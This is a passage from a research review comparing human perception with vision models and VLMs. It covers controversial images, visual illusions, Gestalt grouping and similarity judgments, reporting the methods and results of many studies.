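On real images, however, the ordinary classifiers predicted people's ratings of digits better than the two generative models did, and an ordinary classifier was also best on photographs. Testing models on only real or only controversial images is therefore not enough. The study of face ratings recommends using accuracy on controversial images to compare models, not as an absolute grade, because these are images on which the models disagree.

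### Testing adversarially trained classifiers against each other

Pixel-by-pixel searches with adversarially trained models often produced pictures that people couldn't recognise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided this by searching only images that a generator trained on photographs can make. They used adversarially trained ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L classifiers.

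For each image, they assigned one category to each of two classifiers, such as "lion" and "golden retriever", and minimised

−log p_A(lion|x) − log p_B(golden retriever|x)

This value is close to zero only if each classifier is confident in its own category. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted 130 numbers, 128 for the generator's noise input and two for the mixture of the categories. The algorithm needs each classifier's probabilities but no gradients. It produced three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, for a total of 1,008 images.

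Sixty people each judged 168 of the images online, with no time limit, so that every image had ten judgements. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each predictor matched a person's choice.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made with it | 48.6–51.3% |
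| The same classifiers, on images made with two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| One other person, on all images | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people, on images made with each of the four | 85.0–86.8% |

The four classifiers matched people's choices no better than guessing on images made with them, and the ambiguity of the images doesn't explain this. When all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people were certain, the classifiers matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice of other people matched about 93%. An analysis that took confidence into account found weak agreement only for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

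The way the images were made partly determines the scores in the first row. Each person has to agree with exactly one of the two classifiers used to make an image, so the four scores must average about 50% however human-like the classifiers are. A single classifier can still score much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with realistic variation, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came near this, so none has human category boundaries. The scores don't measure how often the classifiers differ from people on other images, because the search deliberately selected images on which the classifiers disagreed.

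The 17 other classifiers are better evidence of a general gap, since they weren't used to make the images. On average they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Classifiers that were more resistant to adversarial changes did not reliably agree more with people.

### Why this can fit with the metamer results

In the metamer experiments, people recognised late-stage metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily than those of standard networks. Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, so their results don't show that adversarial training is unhelpful. When Golan and colleagues built images to separate an adversarially trained classifier from a standard one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

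The two tests also use images from different parts of image space. Late-stage metamers match ordinary photographs, which the model usually classifies with confidence, while controversial images lie where two models' decision boundaries conflict. Adversarial training keeps a model's answers stable near its training photographs, here within 4/255 per pixel value, but does not specify where the boundary should be beyond that range.

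Suppose pictures lie along a line from 0, a clear photograph of a lion, to 10, a clear photograph of a golden retriever. Training keeps a model's answers stable within 1 unit of each photograph, so one model could switch from "lion" to "golden retriever" at 3 and another at 7. If people switch at 5, each model agrees with them along 80% of the line. But a search for pictures on which the two models disagree returns only those between 3 and 7, and if it covers that range evenly, each model agrees with people on half of them.

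Classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with people more often than those that were, so some of the conflicts must come from peculiarities of individual models, as with metamers. Here too, nobody can run the search on a person to check whether people have peculiarities of their own.

### From duck to rabbit in small steps

Researchers can also measure where a category boundary lies without searching for conflicts. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* used CLIP's text encoder to turn "a duck" and "a rabbit" into vectors, mixed them in different proportions, and gave the mixtures to an image generator. The mixtures for the 300 pictures ranged from 30% to 70% rabbit. The pictures also varied in guidance scale, the setting for how strongly the generator follows the mixture.

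Nineteen people saw each mixture of a duck and a rabbit for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight image classifiers gave probabilities for both animals, and the researchers converted these into simulated choices. At a middle guidance scale of 7.5, people switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at 48% rabbit on average, while the classifiers switched at between 40% and 45.5%. So people would usually call a picture made with 46.5% rabbit a duck, while all eight classifiers would usually call it a rabbit. A second experiment, with 20 people and mixtures of elephants and rabbits, found a similar but smaller difference.

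We have no reason to expect human vision to switch at the midpoint of a mixture of CLIP vectors, so the gap between people and classifiers matters more than how far either is from 50%. Part of that gap may come from the labels, because the classifiers had no general "duck" category. The researchers instead averaged the probabilities for "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and a typical generated duck might not fit either well.

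The curves fitted to the classifiers' choices were also generally steeper than those fitted to people's choices. This comparison is hard to trust because most of the reported slopes lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals. Lapses of attention could also flatten people's curves.

### Use on VLMs and their encoders

The eigen-distortion, digit, adversarially trained classifier and duck–rabbit experiments tested vision models other than VLMs. The duck–rabbit study used CLIP only to help make the pictures, and its researchers leave VLMs to future work.

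Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used the sensitivity matrix to measure distances between images, not to synthesise them, for 14 image encoders, including CLIP. Their J describes how an encoder's final output depends on the features from an early layer, not on the pixels. They averaged JᵀJ over crops from 100 photographs and kept only the feature directions that most affected the output. For all 14 encoders, distances in these directions matched human ratings of distorted pictures better than distances between the raw features did.

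They studied DINOv2 in most detail and kept 64 of its 384 directions. In one example, JPEG compression and colour noise caused almost the same pixel error, but people rated the compressed picture much worse (1.66 against 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 9). The 64 directions contained 14.3% of the feature change caused by compression but only 6.4% of the change caused by noise. This suggests that the encoder's later layers ignore some of the same changes that people ignore. However, Berardino and colleagues' models also looked equally good on ratings of standard distortions before the eigen-distortions separated them.

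The eigen-distortion test should be possible with CLIP. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) estimated how several encoders' outputs depend on the pixels and found that CLIP's sensitivity, like DINOv2's, is concentrated in a few directions. CLIP should therefore predict a large difference between the most and least noticeable distortions, and measuring people's detection thresholds could easily show that this prediction is wrong.

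The evolutionary search for controversial images is more practical for closed VLMs, but like Stretch-and-Squeeze, it works best with access to answer probabilities and takes many queries. Reznik and colleagues used 22 candidate images per round for up to 500 rounds, so one controversial image could take 11,000 queries to each of the two models.

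## Illusions and grouping: asking a model how an image looks

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have short fins at both ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back like arrowheads, even after you measure them. Most of the tests so far measured whether an observer notices a difference between images. An illusion tests whether an observer reports a difference that doesn't exist, and whether it is in the same direction that people report.

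Vision scientists call the fins inducers because they cause the effect. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces human illusions to several stages of vision. The retina exaggerates contrast at edges, which produces false light and dark bands, while later stages can misjudge size by interpreting a flat drawing as having depth. The paper also cites evidence that image classifiers trained only to recognise objects respond to some brightness and size illusions much as people do. Those classifiers were not trained on descriptions of illusions, so a VLM could in principle show a human-like illusion without having learned about it from text.

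### Measuring the size of an illusion

The size of an illusion is the real difference needed to cancel it. Suppose a researcher keeps the line with outward fins at 100 pixels, varies the length of the other line, and asks which is longer. A person picks the line with outward fins in 90% of trials when the other line is also 100 pixels, in 70% when it is 105, and in 50% when it is 110. The point of subjective equality is then 110 pixels, so the size of the illusion is 10% of the line's length. Without fins, the point should be close to 100 pixels.

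This requires controlling the inducers and the real difference separately. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) controls both, using code adapted from a program that draws illusions. But it made the real differences easy for people to see, so it leaves out the small differences at which the two parts would seem to match.

Most VLM studies instead ask the model to choose from a few fixed answers, such as "top", "bottom" or "same". This takes much less work than measuring a point of subjective equality, which requires many versions of each figure. That measurement also requires the model's answers to change gradually as the real difference grows, and they may not. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered illusion figures at ten strengths so that the usual answer was no longer true. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, so its response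 curve was too flat to have a measurable midpoint.

Fixed-choice answers show the direction of an illusion but not its size. A model that overestimates a line's length by 1% and another that overestimates it by 30% could both answer "top" every time.

*Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* is an exception because it fits psychometric functions to VLMs' answers. It varies both how closely a picture resembles a known illusion and how strong the visual evidence is. The evidence had to be several times stronger to offset even part of the models' bias towards the familiar answer.

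### Famous figures

Illusion figures appear all over the web, usually with an explanation. A VLM asked about the Müller-Lyer figure may recognise it and repeat what people say about it without comparing the lines.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this with altered versions of ten famous figures. In one, the Müller-Lyer lines had very different lengths, and in another, an ordinary duck replaced the ambiguous duck–rabbit drawing. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro described most of the altered figures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some control images, which lacked the elements that induce the illusion. Ullman scored the answers himself and had no human participants, and the models are now old.

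Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, did test people, asking separately which part is bigger and which part appears bigger. In their "fake" illusions, the part that the inducers make look bigger is actually bigger, so both questions have the same answer. The table shows how often both answers were right.

| Figures | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
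|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Matching fake illusions | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake illusions without inducers | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

The human column uses the most common answer among 52 people, on a smaller set of figures. The last two rows include only figures for which the model answered the genuine version correctly, which leaves 21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude.

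GPT-4o seemed to do better than people on genuine illusions, but its answers mostly stayed the same when the parts really differed. Recall of the famous figure explains part of this, because GPT-4o did better without the inducers, the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. Claude 3.5 did badly even without them. It may have been biased toward answering "same", or failed to detect the differences.

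### Eight ways to ask about the same picture

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 25 illusions of length, size, angle, lightness, colour, depth, motion and illusory contours (edges that people see where none exist). Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control. For illusions that compare two parts, the reversed version moves the inducers (the elements that cause the illusion) so that the other part should look bigger, longer or lighter. Each version, including the control, is drawn four times with different colours, sizes and layouts, which makes 300 images.

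The models answered a question about each image at eight "rungs". These are the rungs for the Müller-Lyer figure.

| Rung | What the model is told or asked |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact (the line that should look shorter is slightly longer), then which line looks longer |
| 0 | Which line looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances, then which line looks longer |
| 2 | Which line is actually longer |
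| 3 | That this is an illusion, then which line looks longer |
| 4 | That this is an illusion of length, then which line looks longer |
| 5 | The illusion's name, then which line looks longer |
| 6 | That the lines are equal, then which line looks longer |

Watanabe used three wordings per rung and repeated each one 16 times, which gave 115,200 answers per model setting. Watanabe ran both models with thinking (reasoning before the answer) on and off, for 460,800 answers in total.

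A simple count of illusion answers would be misleading. A model may prefer the word "top", and the wording at rung 6, "Even so, which line looks longer?", invites it to pick a side. For the 13 illusions that compare two sides, Watanabe therefore used the direction measure

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

where n_ill is the number of answers that name the side people would choose and n_other the number that name the other side. D covers the normal and reversed images together and leaves out answers of "same". A model that always says "top" is right about the normal images and wrong about the reversed ones, so it gets 0.5. A model whose choices always follow the inducers gets 1.

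The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. The measure for these is the stimulus effect, Δ, which is the share of answers that fit the illusion on illusion images minus the same share on control images. If a model reports a triangle in 95% of the illusion images and 94% of the controls, Δ is only 0.01, which means its answer hardly depends on whether the illusion is there.

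Watanabe calls an illusion stimulus-driven if the 95% confidence interval for D lies entirely above 0.5 and at least 10% of answers name a side, or if the 95% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely above 0.

| Model setting | Illusion answers, rung 2 (actual) | Illusion answers, rung 6 (told the truth) | Average D, rung 6 | Stimulus-driven illusions, rung 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
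| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The models almost never gave the illusion answer when asked about the physical fact, but they did when asked about appearance. Naming the illusion or stating the truth did not reduce these answers, although the warning at rung 1 did. The models resemble people in this respect, since the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. Haiku without thinking is the exception, because its choice of side barely followed the inducers.

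The false fact at rung −1 did not override the illusions either. On illusion images, D was between 0.81 and 0.87, so the models mostly named the side that people would choose rather than the one they had been told was larger. On control images, where nothing contradicted the false statement, Sonnet named the stated side in about 84% of the answers that picked a side.

The Müller-Lyer illusion and the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it, were among the most consistent. Müller-Lyer had a D of 1.00 for Sonnet at both rung 0 and rung 6. The Ponzo illusion, which places two equal bars between converging lines, had a clear effect only on Haiku with thinking.

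A model may fail to report an illusion because the drawing doesn't produce one, and we can't rule this out without testing the drawing on people. Watanabe had no human participants and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research. Shinozaki and colleagues had to drop their own Ponzo figure because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference in length.

### Illusions reported in the control images

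For five figures, the models gave the typical illusion answer even when the image did not contain the illusion. In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle between discs that have wedges cut out of them, provided the wedges face inwards. The models also reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of the control images, where the wedges faced outwards. They called a set of rings without any twist a spiral, as if it were the Fraser spiral. They also said that control versions of two motion illusions, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, moved or shimmered. The models had evidently recognised the general shape of these figures. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before they replied.

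The fifth figure is the "rotating snakes", a still picture that seems to turn. Both models reported that the control image rotated, although people don't see it move. But Sonnet did use the order of light and dark patches to choose a direction. The direction of the apparent motion depends on that order, and Sonnet with thinking named the predicted direction in 99% of its side answers at rung 0. Without thinking, it did so in 61%. Haiku named the same direction whatever the order.

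The snakes show the limit of D. Reversing the inducers rules out a memorised answer such as "the top line", but not a memorised rule such as "the line with outward fins looks longer". A model that finds the fins and applies this rule gets a D of 1, whatever it registers about the lengths. Thinking raised Haiku's average D from 0.55 to 0.77 at rung 6. We would expect this if the model were working out the answer from a rule, but thinking might also help it inspect the picture. Watanabe accepts that his data can't separate a perceptual illusion from knowledge of how people describe these figures.

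### When the parts really differ

The answers at rung 2 have a similar problem. The two parts of Watanabe's illusion figures are always physically equal, so "same" is both the correct answer and the textbook one. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images without inducers, where Sonnet picked the larger side in at least 99% of cases. We don't know whether Sonnet would detect the same difference between two lines with fins.

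Sun and colleagues tested this case with other models. Their framework, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions with questions about physical facts, such as whether two lines are equal in length. The altered images keep the elements that induce the illusion but change the fact. Matching controls have the same change without those elements. Each question also has a reversed version ("Are the lines different in length?"), and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

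| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 got about half of the altered controls right, so it could often detect the change, but it almost never reported the same kind of change in an illusion figure. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Müller-Lyer figure, where it correctly judged 94% of the altered lines without fins but only 1% of those with fins.

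Sun and colleagues summarise each model with a ratio, R, which divides the drop in accuracy from original to altered illusions by the corresponding drop for controls. For GPT-5, R is 87.3/44.3 = 1.97, which they interpret as memory overriding vision. Low values are ambiguous because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Qwen2.5-VL-3B (R = 0.13) did badly on both altered illusions and altered controls, which the team attributes to weak vision. Claude Haiku 4.5 (R = 0.23) did slightly better on altered illusions than on original ones, and they interpret this as attention to the picture.

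The best evidence of recall comes from figures with parts missing. When the researchers removed the two central circles from the Ebbinghaus figure, leaving only the surrounding ones, GPT-5 still said every time that the central circles were the same size, but none of the Claude models did.

Some of the errors on altered images could be human-like, because a real difference that opposes the illusion can cancel it, and a person would then also call the parts equal. Sun and colleagues measured how strong a change must be for people to notice it reliably, but only on a subset of the images. GPT-5's accuracy on controls also fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger, which is puzzling because a larger difference should be easier to see.

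On size illusions, adding an instruction to judge only by "direct visual perception" raised GPT-5's accuracy from 2% to 66% on altered figures but lowered it from 98% to 14% on the originals. Sun and colleagues describe this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. But a person judging only by appearance would also say that the original figures have unequal parts. The instruction may therefore have turned a question about facts into one about appearance, much as Watanabe's rungs did. GPT-5 still got every unaltered control right, so it had not simply become more likely to answer "different".

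### Drawing the right line and ignoring it

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing on a picture, cropping it and comparing the crops. Their pictures for this task came from VI-Probe, so their results are not independent of those from Sun and colleagues. Without tools, the models were almost always right about the original illusions but did much worse than guessing on the altered ones.

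In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bent against a background of radiating lines. When the lines in an altered version really were bent, the model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. The picture then showed the bent line curving away from the reference, but the model often still answered that the line was straight. Wang and Wang base this on reading the models' transcripts and give no accuracy figures.

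Another of their examples is weaker. A tool reported two greys as #8F8F8F and #909090, and the model called them effectively the same. These greys are one step apart on a 256-level scale, so a person would give the same answer.

Wang and Wang attribute the errors to the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is a genuine one. They doubt that the models share human perceptual mechanisms, partly because the errors go in only one direction. The training data explains the repeated "equal" answers well, but this does not rule out human-like effects in the encoder, since image classifiers with no language training also show some.

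### Why the studies seem to disagree

Watanabe found that models' answers changed with the picture, while the other studies found that the answers stayed the same after the picture had changed. Differences in what the studies changed and what they asked explain much of this conflict.

| Study | Models | Main question | Real differences with inducers present | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
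| Watanabe | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | How it looks | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 15, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 and 4.5 | What is true | Yes | On a subset |
| Wang and Wang | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite | What is true | Yes | No |
| Shinozaki and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, two LLaVA-NeXT models | Both | Yes | 52 |

Watanabe moved the inducers in figures whose parts were always equal, while Sun and colleagues left the inducers in place and changed the parts. A model would do well in Watanabe's experiment and badly on the altered figures of VI-Probe if it detected which way the fins point, applied the rule about their effect, and treated the lines in such figures as always equal.

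The newer Claude models may also simply be better at comparing lengths. No model appears in both Watanabe's study and VI-Probe, so the published results can't settle this. A researcher could easily test it by using Watanabe's public drawing code to add a 10% difference to the figures with inducers.

Researchers can also reduce the problem of recall by using less famous pictures. For *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2025) generated 19,000 realistic images containing colour illusions and found human-like biases in every VLM they tested. A model is less likely to have memorised an answer for a newly generated scene than for the Müller-Lyer figure, although it may still have learned the general rule that surroundings change how a colour looks.

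### Grouping: more accurate but not more human

People also organise what they see into groups and whole shapes. Early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists described principles for this, including similarity (we group things that look alike) and closure (we complete shapes with missing parts). To test a model for these effects, researchers can ask it what it sees, without mentioning appearance, and compare its answers with people's.

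Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 15 image encoders and 30 models that answer in words, seven of them open and 23 closed. They reused pictures and human data from earlier experiments in four tasks:

- naming the object in a black silhouette, from 16 categories
- picking the odd one out of three coloured marks
- counting the differently coloured groups of points in a chart
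- picking the odd one out of three photographed objects

For encoders, they compared vectors or trained a simple readout.

Only the silhouettes have both a correct answer and a record of which pictures individual people got wrong. Athreya and Malladi used this record to calculate error consistency, κ:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. If each is right 80% of the time, unrelated errors give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ averaged 0.489 across pairs of the ten people and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

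| Observer | Silhouettes named correctly | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| CLIP encoder | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP encoder | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Idefics2-8B | 82.5% | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.3% | 0.329 |

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5) were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Every open VLM that beat human accuracy made errors that were less human-like than those of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not beat human accuracy.

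Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so the data don't support the general trade-off between accuracy and human-like errors that the paper's title suggests. The least accurate encoders, such as BEiT and MAE, also made some of the least human-like errors. In some groups of models, however, the more accurate models' errors were less human-like.

This may happen because a model uses cues that people don't, and so succeeds on silhouettes that people find hard and fails on easy ones. The effect also comes partly from how κ is calculated. A model that names every silhouette correctly makes no errors to share with people, so its κ is 0 however it recognises the shapes. With only 80 silhouettes, a few pictures can change κ noticeably, so the large gap between two successive versions of Claude Opus may be partly chance.

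The silhouettes are also a doubtful test of closure because they are filled shapes with complete outlines, so observers don't have to fill in a gap. The Kanizsa triangle tests closure more directly, and the models in Watanabe's study reported a triangle whether or not the gaps lined up to form one.

In the colour task, the target was the mark that people had judged least like the other two. The encoder DINOv2 matched the human choice 70% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Pro matched it 77% of the time. A model that always named the same position could score 35%, and only three of the seven open VLMs beat that. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 35%, while a CLIP encoder scored 51%. This may be another case where a VLM's answers don't reflect all the information the encoder keeps, but the encoders received each mark separately, whereas the VLMs had to find all three in one numbered picture.

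The counting task tested whether models share a human limit. People can tell apart about 6 to 12 colour groups at once, so a model that groups as people do should become less accurate around that number. None of the model types showed this pattern.

### What a reported appearance says about the representation

When Sonnet answers that the line with outward fins looks longer, and switches to the other line when the fins are reversed, information about the fins' position and direction must have reached the language model. This does not show that the model represents the line as longer. It could represent both lengths accurately and base its answer on learned information about how fins affect apparent length.

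The contrast between Watanabe's two kinds of question is some evidence for the second explanation. In the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues, people's most common answer about the physical fact was wrong for 37.5% of the genuine illusions, because the illusion misled them about both the fact and the appearance. Sonnet gave the illusion answer to fewer than 1% of the physical questions. Either the inducers did not distort its information about the parts, or it recognised the figures and gave the learned answer that the parts are equal.

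Measuring a point of subjective equality could separate these possibilities. A researcher would show the model pairs of Müller-Lyer lines with fins, whose real lengths differ by varying amounts, and ask which line is actually longer, without allowing "same" as an answer. If the fins distort the lengths inside the model, the midpoint of its response curve will shift, as it does for people. If the model has accurate lengths, the midpoint will stay at zero. If it only recognises the figure, its choices will hardly depend on the lengths.

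With an open model, a researcher can look for the distortion in the network's activations instead of asking the model questions. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, proposes training a decoder to estimate a line's length from these activations, using pictures in which the fins are scattered away from the line, and then testing it on real Müller-Lyer figures. If the network is human-like, the decoder should overestimate lines with outward fins and underestimate lines with inward ones, and sharper fins should have a larger effect. If the decoder estimates the lengths correctly from the activations of a VLM's encoder, but the VLM answers that one line looks longer, the illusion probably arises after the encoder.

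## Comparing similarity judgments across many objects and colours

People find a dog more similar to a wolf than to a bus. A same-or-different test misses this, because people can easily tell the dog from either one. Researchers can use similarity judgments to check whether a model ranks pairs of images in the same order as people do, even when neither the model nor a person would confuse the two images in a pair.

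### From judgments to a table

The simplest way to collect similarity judgments is to show people two images and ask for a rating, for example from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). This takes a lot of work, because 360 images make 64,620 pairs.

In the odd-one-out task, the observer sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The third image provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food when the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead. In multi-arrangement, another method, people drag many images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different they seem.

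All these methods can produce a table with one dissimilarity for each pair of images. For an encoder, researchers calculate the dissimilarity from the two images' vectors, often as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose people and a model produce these tables for four photographs.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 2 |
| Car and bus | 3 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 7 | 9 |
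| Wolf and car | 9 | 7 |
| Dog and bus | 10 | 12 |
| Wolf and bus | 12 | 10 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns. The first two pairs have the same rank in both columns, and each of the other four differs by one rank, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89. The two systems also agree on every odd-one-out question about these photographs. For example, given the dog, the wolf and the car, both would pick the car.

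Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of pairwise dissimilarities into a map, placing the images so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. For the wolf, dog, car and bus, a single line is enough. On the map from people's judgments, the wolf is at 0, the dog at 2, the car at 9 and the bus at 12. The model's map is the same except that the dog and the wolf are swapped. Shifting or flipping a map doesn't change any of its distances. Real tables usually need several dimensions, and the fit isn't exact.

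### Matching two tables without labels

RSA assumes that the dog in one table corresponds to the dog in the other. Unsupervised alignment drops this assumption and searches for the pairing of images that makes the two tables agree best. In the example, pairing each photograph with itself leaves four entries that differ by 2, so the squared differences add up to 16. Pairing people's dog with the model's wolf, and people's wolf with the model's dog, makes the tables match perfectly. The alignment therefore gets only two of the four objects right, though all four are in the right category, and the correlation of 0.89 does not show this.

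With four images, a computer can try all 24 pairings. For larger sets, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is the dissimilarity between objects i and j for people, D′_kl is the dissimilarity between objects k and l for the model, and Γ_ik is how much of object i the method assigns to object k. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times with different random starts and settings.

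One study compared people's odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects with the final-layer vectors of several types of network. CLIP models did best, matching about 20% of the objects correctly. A random pairing would match about one object correctly, and even the best of 500 random pairings would usually match about five. Networks trained on images without labels or text matched individual objects no better than chance, but matched categories, such as animals or vehicles, more often than chance.

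Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps a model form precise object representations. This is plausible, but the publicly available networks they compared also differed in architecture and training data.

### A map of rocks from a VLM's ratings

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked VLMs to rate every pair of 360 rock photographs for visual similarity on a scale of 1 to 9. They used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map. For CLIP and an image classifier, they made the maps from distances between vectors instead.

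They then used Procrustes analysis to rotate, shift and stretch each map to fit a map from people's ratings of the same rocks. The dimensions of the map from people's ratings include lightness, grain size, shininess and hue. Stretching each dimension separately can reveal agreement that RSA misses. If a model and a person both order rocks by lightness and grain size but weight those dimensions differently, their similarity tables may correlate poorly even though their dimensions match. Because of this stretching, a good fit doesn't show that the model and people find the same pairs of rocks most alike.

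The team also tested whether the maps could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten geological categories. The team predicted their answers with the generalized context model, which assumes that people compare a new rock with remembered examples. The similarity of two rocks is e^(−cd), where d is their distance on the map and c is a fitted constant. Suppose c is 1 and a new rock is at distance 1 from the only remembered granite and 2 from the only remembered basalt. The similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, so the simplest version of the model predicts that people will answer "granite" 73% of the time.

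In the table, the extended version adds ratings on five further dimensions and lets the dimensions have different weights.

| Source of the map | Average correlation with human dimensions | Correlation for hue | Variation in people's classifications explained | Same, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | – | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
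| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP (vector distances) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 (vector distances) | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's classifications better than the map from people's own similarity ratings. Llama-4-Scout's map also did in the basic version, but the other two VLMs' maps did worse than the human map. Sanders and colleagues suggest that a VLM's ratings can act as a less noisy version of human judgments.

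The human map is a weak basis for comparison because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. More ratings might have closed the gap. GPT-4o may also have recognised some of the rock types and rated rocks of the same type as more alike. Its map would then separate the categories people had learned, for reasons that have little to do with perception. Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o on average but predicted the classifications much less well, so matching those dimensions can't fully explain GPT-4o's result.

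### Odd one out among 1,854 objects

The largest set of human similarity judgments comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the set contains 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people. That is under 0.5% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets.

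Researchers therefore fit a model to predict the missing answers. It gives each object a score of zero or more on dimensions such as "animal-related" or "metallic". The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the object outside the most similar pair is the most likely odd one out. Suppose a dog and a wolf both score 2 for "animal-related" and 0 for "metallic", while a car scores 0 and 2. The similarity is 4 for the dog and the wolf and 0 for the other two pairs. The predicted chance that a person picks the car is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1 + 1), or 96%.

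Du and colleagues applied this method to models as well as people in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), the models were the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. For both models and for people, 66 dimensions summarised the judgments. The models' dimensions were mostly easy to interpret and corresponded closely to people's. They also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces and places. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the study's 4.7 million judgments to people and models together, whereas other papers give that number for people alone.

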